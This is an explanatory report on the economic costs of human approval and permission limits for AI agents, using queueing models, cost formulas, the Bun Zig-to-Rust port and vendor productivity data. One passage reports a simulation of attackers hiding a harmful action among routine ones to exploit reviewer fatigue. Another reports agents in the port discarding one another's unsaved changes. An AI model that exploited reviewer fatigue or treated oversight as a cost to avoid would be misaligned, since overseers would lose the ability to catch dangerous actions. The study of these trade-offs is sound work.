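# The economic cost of keeping humans in the loop for autonomous AI agents

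## AI agents, permissions and human approval

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through software tools. For example, an agent can open a spreadsheet, correct it and email it to the finance department, whereas a chatbot would answer questions about it. The people who run agents often require a person's approval for certain actions or restrict the files, networks and accounts that an agent can use. These limits help prevent mistakes that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database or paying the wrong account. They can also delay work. An agent that reaches a question at seven in the evening sits idle overnight if the person who could answer it has gone home.

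The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says there is no consensus on what counts as an "agent". In practice, tools matter most, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Coding agents, which write and test software, are the easiest to follow because their makers publish in some detail when the agents stop to ask a human.

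### One task, step by step

Suppose a programmer tells Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix the failing tests in a project. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent will probably run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Each of these steps involves a tool call, which is a single action by the agent, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. The agent uses the result of each call to choose the next, so the programmer can't know the full list of actions at the start.

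Reading a file in the project changes nothing, and the agent does it without asking. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a Manual setting in which the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. It shows an approval prompt and waits until a person allows or refuses that one action. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) calls this kind of stop a human-in-the-loop checkpoint. The pause may last two seconds if the programmer is watching the screen, or an hour if she is in a meeting.

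Claude Code's permission modes differ in how often they ask the user for approval. One allows file edits in the project folder without asking but still asks about most other commands. Bypass mode drops nearly all the prompts. Auto mode replaces the user's approval with an automated check. A second model reviews riskier actions and blocks those it classes as dangerous, while file reads and ordinary edits in the project folder skip the review. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default at the time was to ask for approval of every file write and shell command, so a user could not start a large task and walk away. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode, except at organisations using its configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, where they still start in Manual mode. A cost estimate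 based on the old default therefore describes a setting that most users now have to choose.

Narrow permissions are technical limits on what an agent can reach or change, whether or not anyone is watching. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual for its coding agent Codex, distinguishes these limits from approval. The "sandbox" determines what the agent can do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask. On a programmer's own machine, Codex can by default write only inside the current project and has no network access, so it mostly asks for approval when an action would go beyond the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes an illustrative flow of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 would go beyond it. With manual approval, each of the 720 would have interrupted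 someone. Widening the sandbox reduces the number of prompts but increases the damage the agent can do without asking.

A system can also deny an agent permission without asking a person. Claude Code has a setting that refuses every tool call that would otherwise prompt the user for approval. The session never waits, but any work that needs the missing permission doesn't get done.

All of these settings can apply to the same model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. So two companies with the same agent can face very different costs.

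### Where a person can be placed

A human is in the loop when the agent needs that person's decision to proceed past certain points, and on the loop when the agent proceeds while the person watches and can intervene. These two phrases cover at least five different jobs. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), each position gives the person different information and imposes a different delay and workload.

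Under the strictest arrangement, a human reviewer approves each action before the agent takes it, and the agent waits each time. This suits short tasks, but for long ones, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that approving each action becomes impossible. It recommends human decisions at defined points, set according to the risk and reversibility of the agent's next action.

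The usual compromise is to require approval only before irreversible actions. Someone has to decide in advance which actions those are, and the answer depends on the tools as much as on the action. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a bad edit is easy to undo, but Anthropic warns that these copies don't cover remote databases or live deployments. An email to a customer can't be recalled either. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends steering agents towards drafts, dry runs and recycle bins, which makes some irreversible actions reversible and so removes the reason to ask for approval. The agent also has to ask before it acts, since a request sent after an irreversible action only notifies the person and gives them no control over it.

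A person can approve an agent's plan instead of each action. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a proposal, and in most sessions it cannot edit the source until the programmer accepts. The agent then waits for approval once per task instead of dozens of times. But a plan may leave out details, so someone who approves "clean up the old log files" cannot see that a later command will name the wrong folder.

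A person can also review the work after the agent finishes. In software, this usually means reviewing a pull request, a set of proposed code changes, before it is merged. The agent runs without interruption, and the reviewer gets the whole result at once. But the review comes too late to prevent anything the agent did during the run, such as sending data to an outside server. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, and that assessment has to happen during the run.

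In the last position, the human watches the agent and can interrupt it. Pressing Escape stops Claude Code at once, and otherwise the agent never waits. Anthropic, which sells the agent, argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, without approving every action. This works only if the human is present and paying attention, and it works badly for actions that finish in a fraction of a second.

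In practice, people combine several kinds of oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, found that they set limits beforehand, planned together with the agent, monitored it as it ran and reviewed its work afterwards. Anyone estimating the cost of human oversight therefore has to specify which of these activities the estimate covers.

### Five costs and who bears them

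The most visible cost is the time agents spend waiting for approval. A paused agent uses little computing power, so waiting adds little to the computing bill. The loss is work that arrives late or not at all, and it falls on whoever wanted the result. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) considers the reverse case, in which users wait for agents, and prices their time separately from the charges for running the model. The paper also allows that users may do something else in the meantime. Similarly, a programmer with three agents running loses less when one stops than she would if it were her only one. Trębacz and colleagues, who work for the company that sells Codex, write of "large productivity costs" when a team of agents has to stop every few minutes for permission.

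Reviewing also takes time. Either an employer pays wages for it or users spend their own time, since with most agents, as Mitchell and colleagues observe, the user is also the overseer. Multiplying the minutes by an hourly wage gives a reasonable first estimate, but it can be too low. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who handles many tasks. When she spends longer on one check, every task behind it waits longer. The model adds this delay as a congestion cost, equal to the increase in average waiting time multiplied by the rate at which tasks arrive and by the cost of keeping a task waiting. This cost is close to nothing when the reviewer is idle, but when she is busy it can matter more than her salary, and her colleagues bear it.

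Approval prompts also break the reviewer's concentration. Answering one might take five seconds, but answering it well means recalling what the agent is trying to do, what it has already done and what might follow from this command. Afterwards the reviewer has to refocus on her own work. This disruption affects her first and her employer second, and time sheets don't record it. Her attention is also limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers five hundred, and argues that reviewing routine actions uses attention she will need later for a dangerous one. The decline in attention that follows many routine requests is called approval fatigue.

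Some tasks never start because the agent lacks the necessary access. An agent without network access can't fetch a new software library, and one with read-only access to a customer database can't correct an address. After a few refusals, people stop asking. The business loses the work and its customers lose the service. This is the easiest cost to leave out of an estimate because there is no delay to measure and often no log entry to count.

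Security and IT staff do most of the set-up and record-keeping. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's own use of settings that users cannot override, rules for particular commands, lists of permitted and forbidden internet domains, and logs of requests, approval decisions and results that a security team uses to investigate alerts. Much of this is a fixed cost, so the cost per task is higher for a firm with ten agent tasks a week than for one with ten thousand. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), less supervision during a run moves the work of checking elsewhere, because someone still has to define the agent's authority beforehand, keep evidence, validate the result and repair what went wrong. Removing approval prompts therefore does not save a firm all its oversight spending.

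### Gross cost, net cost and the comparison case

The gross cost of a limit on an AI agent is the output lost and labour spent because of it. The net cost is the gross cost minus the expected harm the limit prevents, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by the reduction in its probability, added up across all harms. A limit with a high gross cost can still have a negative net cost if it prevents enough expected harm.

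*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) turns this trade-off into a small model. Let *a* be the share of an agent's actions that run without review, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β the strength with which errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The expected cost per action is then

(1 − *a*)*c* + *ah*(1 + β*a*)

The total cost combines the cost of review with the expected harm from unreviewed actions. Expected harm grows faster than *a*, the share of actions left unreviewed, because one unnoticed error contributes to the next. The total is lowest at *a*\* = (*c* − *h*)/(2β*h*), if this lies between 0 and 1, where *c* is the review cost per action, *h* is the expected harm per action before errors compound, and β measures how strongly they compound. In the book's examples, an agent should run 78% of its actions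 unreviewed when *h* is about a third of *c*, but only 8% when *h* is 0.8 of *c*. When *h* exceeds *c*, every action should be reviewed.

The model's general form is more useful than its numbers. It assumes that review removes all the harm from an action, which overstates the benefit of approval. If *c* covers only the reviewer's minutes, the model also understates the cost of approval, because it leaves out the time the agent spends waiting and the reviewer's lost concentration. It also treats all actions alike, whereas a sensible reviewer would spend her time on the irreversible ones.

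Both gross and net cost depend on what would have happened without the limit, so estimates can differ enormously even when the arithmetic is correct. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, gives a useful formula for the time needed to get acceptable work. If a model takes time *M* to produce a piece of work, an expert takes time *R* to check it, and a share *w* of attempts is good enough, then repeating until one succeeds takes (*M* + *R*)/*w* on average. If approval prompts add a delay *D* to each attempt, the time becomes (*M* + *D* + *R*)/*w*.

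In a hypothetical example, an agent works on one task at a time for eight hours a day. Each attempt takes 30 minutes, and approval prompts delay it by another 30. If half the attempts fail and every attempt needs a 90-minute check, the agent produces 2 accepted pieces of work a day without the prompts and 1.6 with them. If the agent is so reliable that nobody needs to check its work, it produces 16 without the prompts and 8 with them. The same delay therefore reduces daily output by 0.4 pieces in the first case and 8 in the second.

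The result in this example depends mostly on the long check, whose length is realistic. Expert graders in *GDPval* took 109 minutes on average to assess one piece of work, though grading unfamiliar work is probably slower than reviewing a change to one's own code. For the unreliable agent, the gap may be even smaller, because the reviewer won't need to reread at the end some of what she read at the prompts, and a refusal can stop a hopeless attempt before she spends 90 minutes checking it. A fixed approval rule therefore becomes more expensive as agents improve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, which would limit that cost.

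Estimating the cost of a limit also requires stating what the company would have done instead. A company that would never have run its agent in bypass mode can't count the whole difference from bypass mode as a loss. If it would otherwise have used an automated check, the cost of human approval is only the difference between the two. If it would have used no agent at all, even a heavily restricted agent may be a gain.

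A serious incident can lead people to demand costly limits on AI agents, such as approval mandates, which are binding government or company rules that a person must approve certain agent actions. The demand may fade while the cost continues, and it is uncertain whether a mandate would then last.

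## Calculating the output lost to waiting for approval

Suppose an agent needs *W* minutes of its own working time to finish a task and stops *n* times for approval. Each time, *d* minutes pass before a person notices the request, and she takes another *h* minutes to decide. The task then takes *W* + *n*(*d* + *h*) minutes instead of *W*. Compared with an agent that never stops, the agent's output is

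*W* / (*W* + *n*(*d* + *h*))

If an agent's hour-long task includes 20 approval prompts, and a person takes 2 minutes to notice each one and 20 seconds to decide, the stops add 46.7 minutes. The task then takes 106.7 minutes, so the agent finishes 4.5 tasks in an eight-hour day instead of 8, or 56% of its output without stops. The inputs here and in the calculations that follow are illustrative unless a source is named.

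The number of prompts varies a lot between tasks. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative flow at OpenAI, 7.2% of actions would need approval. At that rate, 20 prompts in an hour would mean about 280 actions, or one action every 13 seconds, which a busy coding agent could manage. But *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure of only about 12 actions for a typical user task. Anyone using the formula should take *n* from their own logs.

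In the example, noticing the prompts takes 40 of the 46.7 minutes. Halving the time needed to decide would raise output only from 56% to 58%, whereas noticing every prompt immediately would raise it to 90%. Long and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, interviewed 14 developers who run several coding agents at once. The developers most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, and one described the result as "wasting my agent's time". The researchers then built a dashboard where a task's card blinks when its agent needs an answer. In short tests, developers completed 63% more tickets per minute with the dashboard, but it also helped them plan the work, so not all of the gain can be attributed to the alerts.

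### Why faster agents lose more

If the agent becomes four times faster but takes the same actions, it still asks for approval 20 times, and the person takes just as long to answer.

| Agent's working time | Prompts | Total time per task | Tasks in 8 hours | Output relative to no prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 20 | 106.7 minutes | 4.5 | 56% |
| 15 minutes | 20 | 61.7 minutes | 7.8 | 24% |
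| 15 minutes | 2 | 19.7 minutes | 24.4 | 76% |

The faster agent finishes more tasks than the slow one, but without prompts it would have finished 32. The share of output lost to a fixed approval rule therefore grows as agents speed up. Cutting the prompts from 20 to 2 more than reverses this increase. A better agent may also need fewer actions to do the same work, which would reduce the number of prompts under the same rule.

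The time people take also limits how much a faster agent can help. Even if the agent worked instantly, each task would still take 46.7 minutes of waiting, so it could be at most 2.3 times faster than the original 106.7 minutes. By Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, if a share *s* of the original time stays fixed, the whole task can become at most 1/*s* times faster. When people account for a tenth of the time, the task can become at most ten times faster.

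### When a waiting agent costs little

The formula measures the output of one agent, but a user can start another while the first one waits. In the original example, 1.8 agents with approval prompts produce as much as one agent without them. Since a paused agent uses little computing power, the extra agent costs almost nothing as long as the user has enough attention to supervise it.

That happens quite soon. Most of the developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed ran two to four agents at once. In the researchers' later test with 16 developers, the average peak was 2.31 agents without the dashboard and 3.25 with it. One interviewed developer, who ran five or six at a time, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Running more agents recovers some of the lost output, but it takes time the user could have spent on something else.

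Some work can also wait. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that only 5 of the 20 deployed systems it examined in detail needed to respond in real time, and that some collected requests and ran them hourly or overnight. If nobody needs a report until morning, a ten-minute wait for approval at midnight loses no output, as long as someone is available then to give it.

Waiting also reduces an agent's output less when approval comes at the end of a task. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) measured how long agents' pull requests took to be merged. The median was 2.2 hours among those that drew a review or comment. An agent that worked for an hour and then stood idle for 2.2 hours would produce 31% of its potential output. But it can start another task as soon as it submits the pull request, so the delay affects whoever wants the code but doesn't reduce the agent's output.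 Of all the merged pull requests, 57.7% were merged within six minutes, though the records don't show whether a person or a bot merged them.

Agents that run nonstop can produce work faster than people review it. Little's law gives the average wait as the backlog divided by the number of items reviewed per day. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies this law to institutions with a fixed number of review hours. If the backlog is 60 pull requests and people review 12 a day, a new one waits five days. If agents submit 15 a day, the backlog grows by three every day, and the wait keeps growing with it.

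### How much one reviewer can approve

Twenty decisions of 20 seconds each take 6.7 minutes, so a reviewer who does nothing else can approve at most nine of the example tasks an hour, or 180 requests. A company with 30 such tasks an hour needs at least four reviewers. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the general rule that the queue grows without limit unless requests arrive more slowly than all the reviewers together can answer them.

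Waits become long well before that point, because requests sometimes arrive together and some take much longer than others. *Queue & AI* calculates the average wait with the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a standard result for one reviewer whose requests arrive at random:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *v*)/2 × *h*

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and *h* is again the average time she takes to decide. The variability *v* is the variance of her decision times divided by *h*², so it is zero if every decision takes the same time.

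Suppose 95% of requests take 10 seconds and the other 5% take 210 seconds. The average is still 20 seconds, but *v* is 4.75. At 7.2 tasks an hour, the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and ρ/(1 − ρ) is 4. The average request then waits 4 × 2.875 × 20 = 230 seconds before she looks at it.

| Tasks per hour | Reviewer busy | Average wait per request | Total time for an hour-long task | Output relative to no prompts |
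|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 50% | 1.0 minute | 86 minutes | 70% |
| 7.2 | 80% | 3.8 minutes | 143 minutes | 42% |
| 8.1 | 90% | 8.6 minutes | 239 minutes | 25% |

Agents wait longer for the reviewer who is busy 80% of the time than they did for the distracted programmer who took two minutes to notice each prompt, even though the reviewer is at her desk all day. If a manager sends her more work because she is idle a fifth of the time, the delays will get much worse.

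These figures assume that new tasks keep arriving no matter how long the queue is. If a fixed group of agents shares the reviewer, the waits eventually stop growing, because a waiting agent sends no new requests. But the group still can't finish more than nine tasks an hour, however many agents the company adds.

In the *Queue & AI* model, it is rational for a busy reviewer to raise the risk threshold above which she examines an output, and to spend less time on each one she examines, because every minute of review delays the rest of the queue. Some of the errors she lets through return as rework, which takes up the same people's time.

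### Nights and weekends

Someone who answers prompts eight hours a day, five days a week, is available for 40 of the week's 168 hours. An agent that asks for approval every three minutes stops almost as soon as she leaves. If it works at 56% of its potential during her 40 hours, it does 22.5 hours of work a week, or 13% of what an agent without prompts could do by running all week. For the agent that is four times faster, the figure is 6%.

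This comparison assumes the agent has enough tasks to last through the weekend. A programmer who gives her agent two tasks a day will lose far less. The loss also depends on when the agent asks for approval. If it asks all its questions before she goes home, it can work through the night, but a single question at seven in the evening can leave it idle for 14 hours. A company could instead have someone on duty around the clock, but covering all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people working 40 hours each.

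### The best share of actions to review

The cost model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* can help decide how many actions a person should review. The symbols *a* (the unreviewed share), *c* (the cost of one review) and β (how strongly errors spread) keep their meanings. Since *h* now means decision time, let *L* be the expected harm from one unreviewed action before errors spread. The expected cost per action is then

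*T*(*a*) = (1 − *a*)*c* + *aL*(1 + β*a*)

Leaving slightly more actions unreviewed saves review costs at the rate *c* and adds expected harm at the rate *L*(1 + 2β*a*). The saving stays the same as *a* rises, but the added harm grows. The total cost is lowest where the two are equal, at *c* = *L*(1 + 2β*a*), and solving for *a* gives

*a*\* = (*c* − *L*)/(2β*L*)

The book gives a figure of 78% for harm of about a third of the review cost and β = 1.5, but this figure follows from a ratio of 0.3, since (1 − 0.3)/(2 × 1.5 × 0.3) = 0.78. A ratio of exactly one third gives 67%. The result is therefore very sensitive to the ratio of harm to review cost, which, according to the book, nobody has estimated for any real agent.

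Under the book's own formula, the cheapest choice is to review nothing when the harm *L* is below *c*/(1 + 2β), which is a quarter of the review cost when β is 1.5. This contradicts the book's claim that full autonomy is never the cheapest choice in this model because the last unreviewed actions are the most expensive.

Leaving out the agent's waiting time can change the estimate of how many actions should be reviewed. Suppose the reviewer's time costs $1 a minute, each minute the agent waits costs $0.50 in delayed work, and an unreviewed action causes $0.45 of expected harm. If the estimate counts only the reviewer's 20 seconds, a review costs $0.33, which is less than the expected harm, so every action should be reviewed. But the agent also waits 2.33 minutes for each decision, which adds $1.17 and brings the cost to $1.50. The ratio of expected harm to review cost is then 0.3, and 78%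 of actions should run unreviewed.

If the agent becomes four times faster, each minute of waiting delays four times as much work. A review then costs $5, and under the model the company should review nothing. This result is extreme because the model treats all actions alike. The book therefore recommends a separate share for each class of action, with no autonomy where the law requires a human decision. When the law requires more review than is optimal under the model, the requirement costs the company the saving it gives up.

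A company may also have too few reviewers to check the best share of its agents' actions. If the agents take 1,000 actions an hour and the company wants a person to review 22% of them, it needs 220 decisions an hour. One reviewer can make 180, so a company with only one has to hire another, speed up decisions or accept more unreviewed actions than it wants.

For the overall budget, the book borrows a rule from research on cybersecurity spending, which is never to spend more than about 37% of the loss that the spending protects against. The rule doesn't fit the book's own model. In its example where harm is 0.8 of the review cost, the best policy spends 0.92*c* per action on review, which is 46% of the 2*c* expected loss without review. Anyone using this model should therefore calculate the optimum directly and ignore the 37% limit.

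### A reviewer who tires

The model above assumes that a reviewer's accuracy stays the same however many requests she answers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* instead simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action until she has answered *C* requests, her capacity. Each request after that lowers her chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, her chance is 60% at her 45th request and 20% from her 65th onwards.

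The simulation applies this reviewer to 125 agent actions, which the author chose to be difficult and labelled by hand. An automated guard gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. A dangerous action can get through because the guard does not refer it or because the reviewer is too tired to catch it. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of failure but increases the second.

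| Reviewer's capacity (*C*) | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, showing the reviewer everything takes more of her time and lets more harmful actions through. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a harmful action among routine ones. In the simulation, a guard that referred 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. A guard that referred 26% stopped every attack until there were about 100 routine actions.

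The shape of the decline in attention is assumed, not fitted to real people, so a company can't use the table to decide what share of actions to refer. The best share also depends on the mix of actions. Two thirds of the test actions were dangerous, whereas most of what a coding agent does is harmless, so the best share in ordinary use is probably much lower than 64%. The model also leaves out the attention that real reviewers recover when they take breaks. But the general argument depends only on attention declining with volume, and both Anthropic and Perplexity have identified approval fatigue as a core weakness, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

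More agents make the problem worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines "oversight saturation" as the point at which agents act faster than people can review them, and warns that it can set in long before any visible failure. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests in a morning can keep up with one agent that sends 20, but three such agents send her 60, so she makes more than half her decisions beyond that capacity.

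### What prompts would have cost the Bun port

Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. In May 2026, AI agents translated its 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust, in 11 days. One engineer, Bun's creator, supervised them and describes the process in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and whose agents did the work, so he had an interest in the project looking good.

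Sumner ran about 50 workflows. Most repeated a loop in which one agent wrote or fixed code, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 agents ran at once. Sumner spent about three hours preparing a translation guide with the model. After that, he mostly watched the workflows, read their output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. He doesn't mention approving individual actions in his account.

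Sumner's log of saved changes, or "commits", shows that the agents did much of their work outside office hours. Only about 34% of the 6,502 commits came between nine and five on weekdays, and 26% came between midnight and eight in the morning. The busiest hour had 695 commits, which a person would have needed almost four hours to approve at 20 seconds each.

With approval prompts, the length of the port would have depended mostly on the number of prompts. Sumner doesn't give the number of agent actions, but his usage figures allow a rough estimate. Anthropic's figures for a typical task are 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, or about 360 tokens per action. (A token is the unit of text a model processes, about three quarters of an English word.) The port used 690 million output tokens, which at that rate is 1.9 million actions.

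Another of Sumner's figures is consistent with this estimate. Agents reread their earlier conversation each time they call the model, and this rereading came to 72 billion tokens. That is about 37,000 tokens for each of the 1.9 million actions, a plausible length for a coding session. The estimate could still be several times too high or too low, because code and ordinary prose use tokens differently.

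The table covers four approval rules for one reviewer who works 40 hours a week. She takes ten minutes to approve a workflow's plan and 20 seconds for anything else, and notices every request immediately during working hours. The lower end of each time range assumes that agents keep working while she decides, and the upper end assumes that they all stop.

| What needs approval | Number of approvals | Reviewer's time | Time to finish the port | Output relative to the actual port |
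|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each workflow's plan | 50 | 8 hours | 11 to 12 days | 92–100% |
| Each commit | 6,502 | 36 hours | 11 to 17 days | 65–100% |
| 7.2% of actions, as in OpenAI's example | 140,000 | 780 hours | 19 to 21 weeks | 7–8% |
| Half of all actions | 970,000 | 5,400 hours | About 2.6 years | About 1% |

The lower end for commits is optimistic because two thirds of them came outside office hours. The bottom two rows leave out fatigue and the time a person takes to notice a request, and no one could make 140,000 careful decisions in a row. But the 11 days already include interruptions, such as a slow disk that froze the agents for minutes at a time.

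At an illustrative wage of $100 an hour, approving every commit would have cost about $3,600 in labour, and approving 140,000 actions about $78,000. Sumner puts the cost of running the models at around $165,000. The third rule would therefore add about half to that cost, but the delay of more than four months would probably matter more to a company.

Some approvals would have been useful. About two minutes into the full translation, the agents began interfering with one another's work by running commands that set aside or discarded unsaved changes. A reviewer might have stopped this if she had realised that commands harmless for one agent cause problems when many agents share a folder. Sumner forbade the commands with one edit to the instructions and had no further decisions to make.

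Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the port by hand, and says Bun would never have attempted it. Under the third rule, the reviewer would have worked 780 hours, about an eighth of the engineers' labour, and the port would have finished in less than half the time. Under the fourth rule, the port would have required almost as much labour as the three engineers doing it by hand, and would have taken more than twice as long as they would.

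## What company and usage data show about the cost

The published figure closest to the cost of approval prompts comes from Anthropic, which sells the agent that shows them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Auto mode still has an automated check, so the figure compares two kinds of oversight rather than prompts with no oversight.

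If removing the prompts raises output by 25%, keeping them makes output 20% lower than it would be without them, because 1/1.25 is 0.8. Under the waiting-time formula, an agent loses 20% of its output when it waits 15 minutes for every hour it works. The 20% loss would combine three of the five costs, since waiting, broken concentration and tasks that users never start all reduce the number of pull requests. It leaves out reviewers' wages and the cost of set-up and record-keeping.

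### Why the 25% is not a causal estimate

Anthropic doesn't say whether auto mode users shipped more than other users, or more than they had before switching. It also gives no sample size, time period or controls.

If the comparison is with other users, auto mode users could be 25% ahead even if the mode did nothing for them. Until August 2026 people had to opt in to auto mode, and people who choose a new tool early tend to differ from their colleagues. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company. Even before adopting AI tools, early adopters had produced more pull requests than other developers, by nearly two standard deviations.

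If the comparison is with the same users' earlier output, it also picks up other changes over that time. In He and colleagues' data, developers produced 1.51 times as many pull requests three months after adopting AI tools and 1.99 times as many after nine. Someone who switched to auto mode halfway through that period would have produced more even without switching.

People also pick the mode to suit the task. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three of Anthropic's customers, including Gusto, which sells software to small businesses, and Nuro, which develops self-driving technology. An engineer at Gusto goes back to checking each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro uses auto mode for all his own coding but approves the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. The tasks left in auto mode are probably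 those an agent can most easily finish alone.

The 25% estimate could also be biased in the other direction, understating what prompts cost the users who see them. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. If the comparison group includes those sessions, many of its members already see no prompts.

Pull requests are a poor measure of value, because a developer can split one change into five. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from Faros AI, a vendor, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks.

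Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If fewer interruptions explained the whole 25%, and all interruptions lasted equally long, agents under the old default would have waited about 17 minutes for every hour they worked. That wait is plausible for users who stay at their desks, but the two figures cover different groups of users, so this is weak evidence that fewer interruptions explain the 25%.

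A randomised trial could measure the cost of human approval by assigning some developers to approve actions and others to an automated check, then counting the work each group finished. Anthropic ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, but it measured whether they caught a dangerous command. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised trials with 4,867 developers and found that an AI assistant raised completed tasks by 26%. Those trials tested access to a code-completion tool, which suggests code as a person types and needs no approval rule. Even with this many developers, the standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. A trial of approval modes would need thousands of developers to distinguish a 25% gain from a 10% one.

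In a larger study of a related question, Microsoft, which owns GitHub, found that engineers opened about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used GitHub Copilot most (cited in He et al.). The study compared each engineer's output across weeks, which removes fixed differences between people, but a busy week may cause both more AI use and more pull requests. The study also measured how much engineers used the tool, regardless of whether they approved its actions.

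### What reviewers' time costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* has the most specific estimate of the wages that Anthropic's figure leaves out. McKinsey puts human oversight at 70 to 75% of the variable running cost of an agent doing a customer-service task in banking, and tokens at 20 to 25%. In customer onboarding, it "would expect" risk and functional experts to review 10 to 20% of runs.

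McKinsey attributes its figures to its own analysis and its work with clients. It doesn't give the number of banks, the reviewers' wages or the length of a review, and it expects the 10 to 20% rather than having measured it. McKinsey, a consultancy, also recommends redesigning workflows to need less review, which is work that consultancies sell.

Another of its examples allows a rough check of these figures. Using an agent to onboard 2,500 customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number of customers adds about $5,000, or $2 per extra customer. If oversight is 70 to 75% of that, it costs $1.40 to $1.50 per customer. If 10 to 20% of runs are reviewed, each review costs $7 to $15, enough for four to nine minutes of an expert's time at $100 an hour. That is about how long a quick check of an application should take, so the figures are at least consistent with one another.

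In the same example, oversight makes up a smaller share of total cost than of variable cost. At 2,500 customers a year, fixed costs account for most of the total, and oversight would be 23 to 38% of the agent's total running cost. At 5,000 customers, it would be 35 to 50%. A manager who took the headline to mean that reviewers account for three quarters of the whole agent budget would overestimate the saving from removing them.

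These shares don't apply to software, where McKinsey itself says token costs are significant. In April 2026, developers at the company studied by He and colleagues used an average of $856 of Claude Code tokens each and produced 44.3 pull requests, or about $19 per pull request. At $100 an hour, $19 pays for about 12 minutes of review. Oversight would reach 70% of the combined cost of tokens and review only if people spent about 27 minutes on each pull request.

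McKinsey's *Is that AI agent worth it?* attributes about 60% of an agentic task's cost to refining answers. The figure comes from a discussion of why token bills keep rising, so it covers computing as well as any human checking. Adding it to the 70 to 75% would count some costs twice.

Official estimates of oversight costs predate these agents. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that human oversight of a high-risk AI system would cost its users about €5,000 to €8,000 a year in time. At €50 an hour, that covers 100 to 160 hours a year, or two to three hours a week, which is enough for 18,000 to 28,800 decisions of 20 seconds each. Approving 7.2% of the actions in the Bun port would have taken 780 hours, so the Commission's figure is of little use for estimating what an approval mandate for agents would cost.

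### When there are more pull requests than people can review

An organisation can afford its reviewers and still have too few of them. The company studied by He and colleagues is a useful example because it put no limit on AI spending. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

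AI may not have caused all of that. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, then subtracted the change in coworkers' output over the same months. Their preferred estimate is that adoption multiplied output by 1.46. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so even this estimate is uncertain, and other methods gave smaller effects.

Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The company mostly closed the gap by accepting less human review.

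| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout the period, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. So the company's capacity for careful review grew only about as fast as its number of reviewers.

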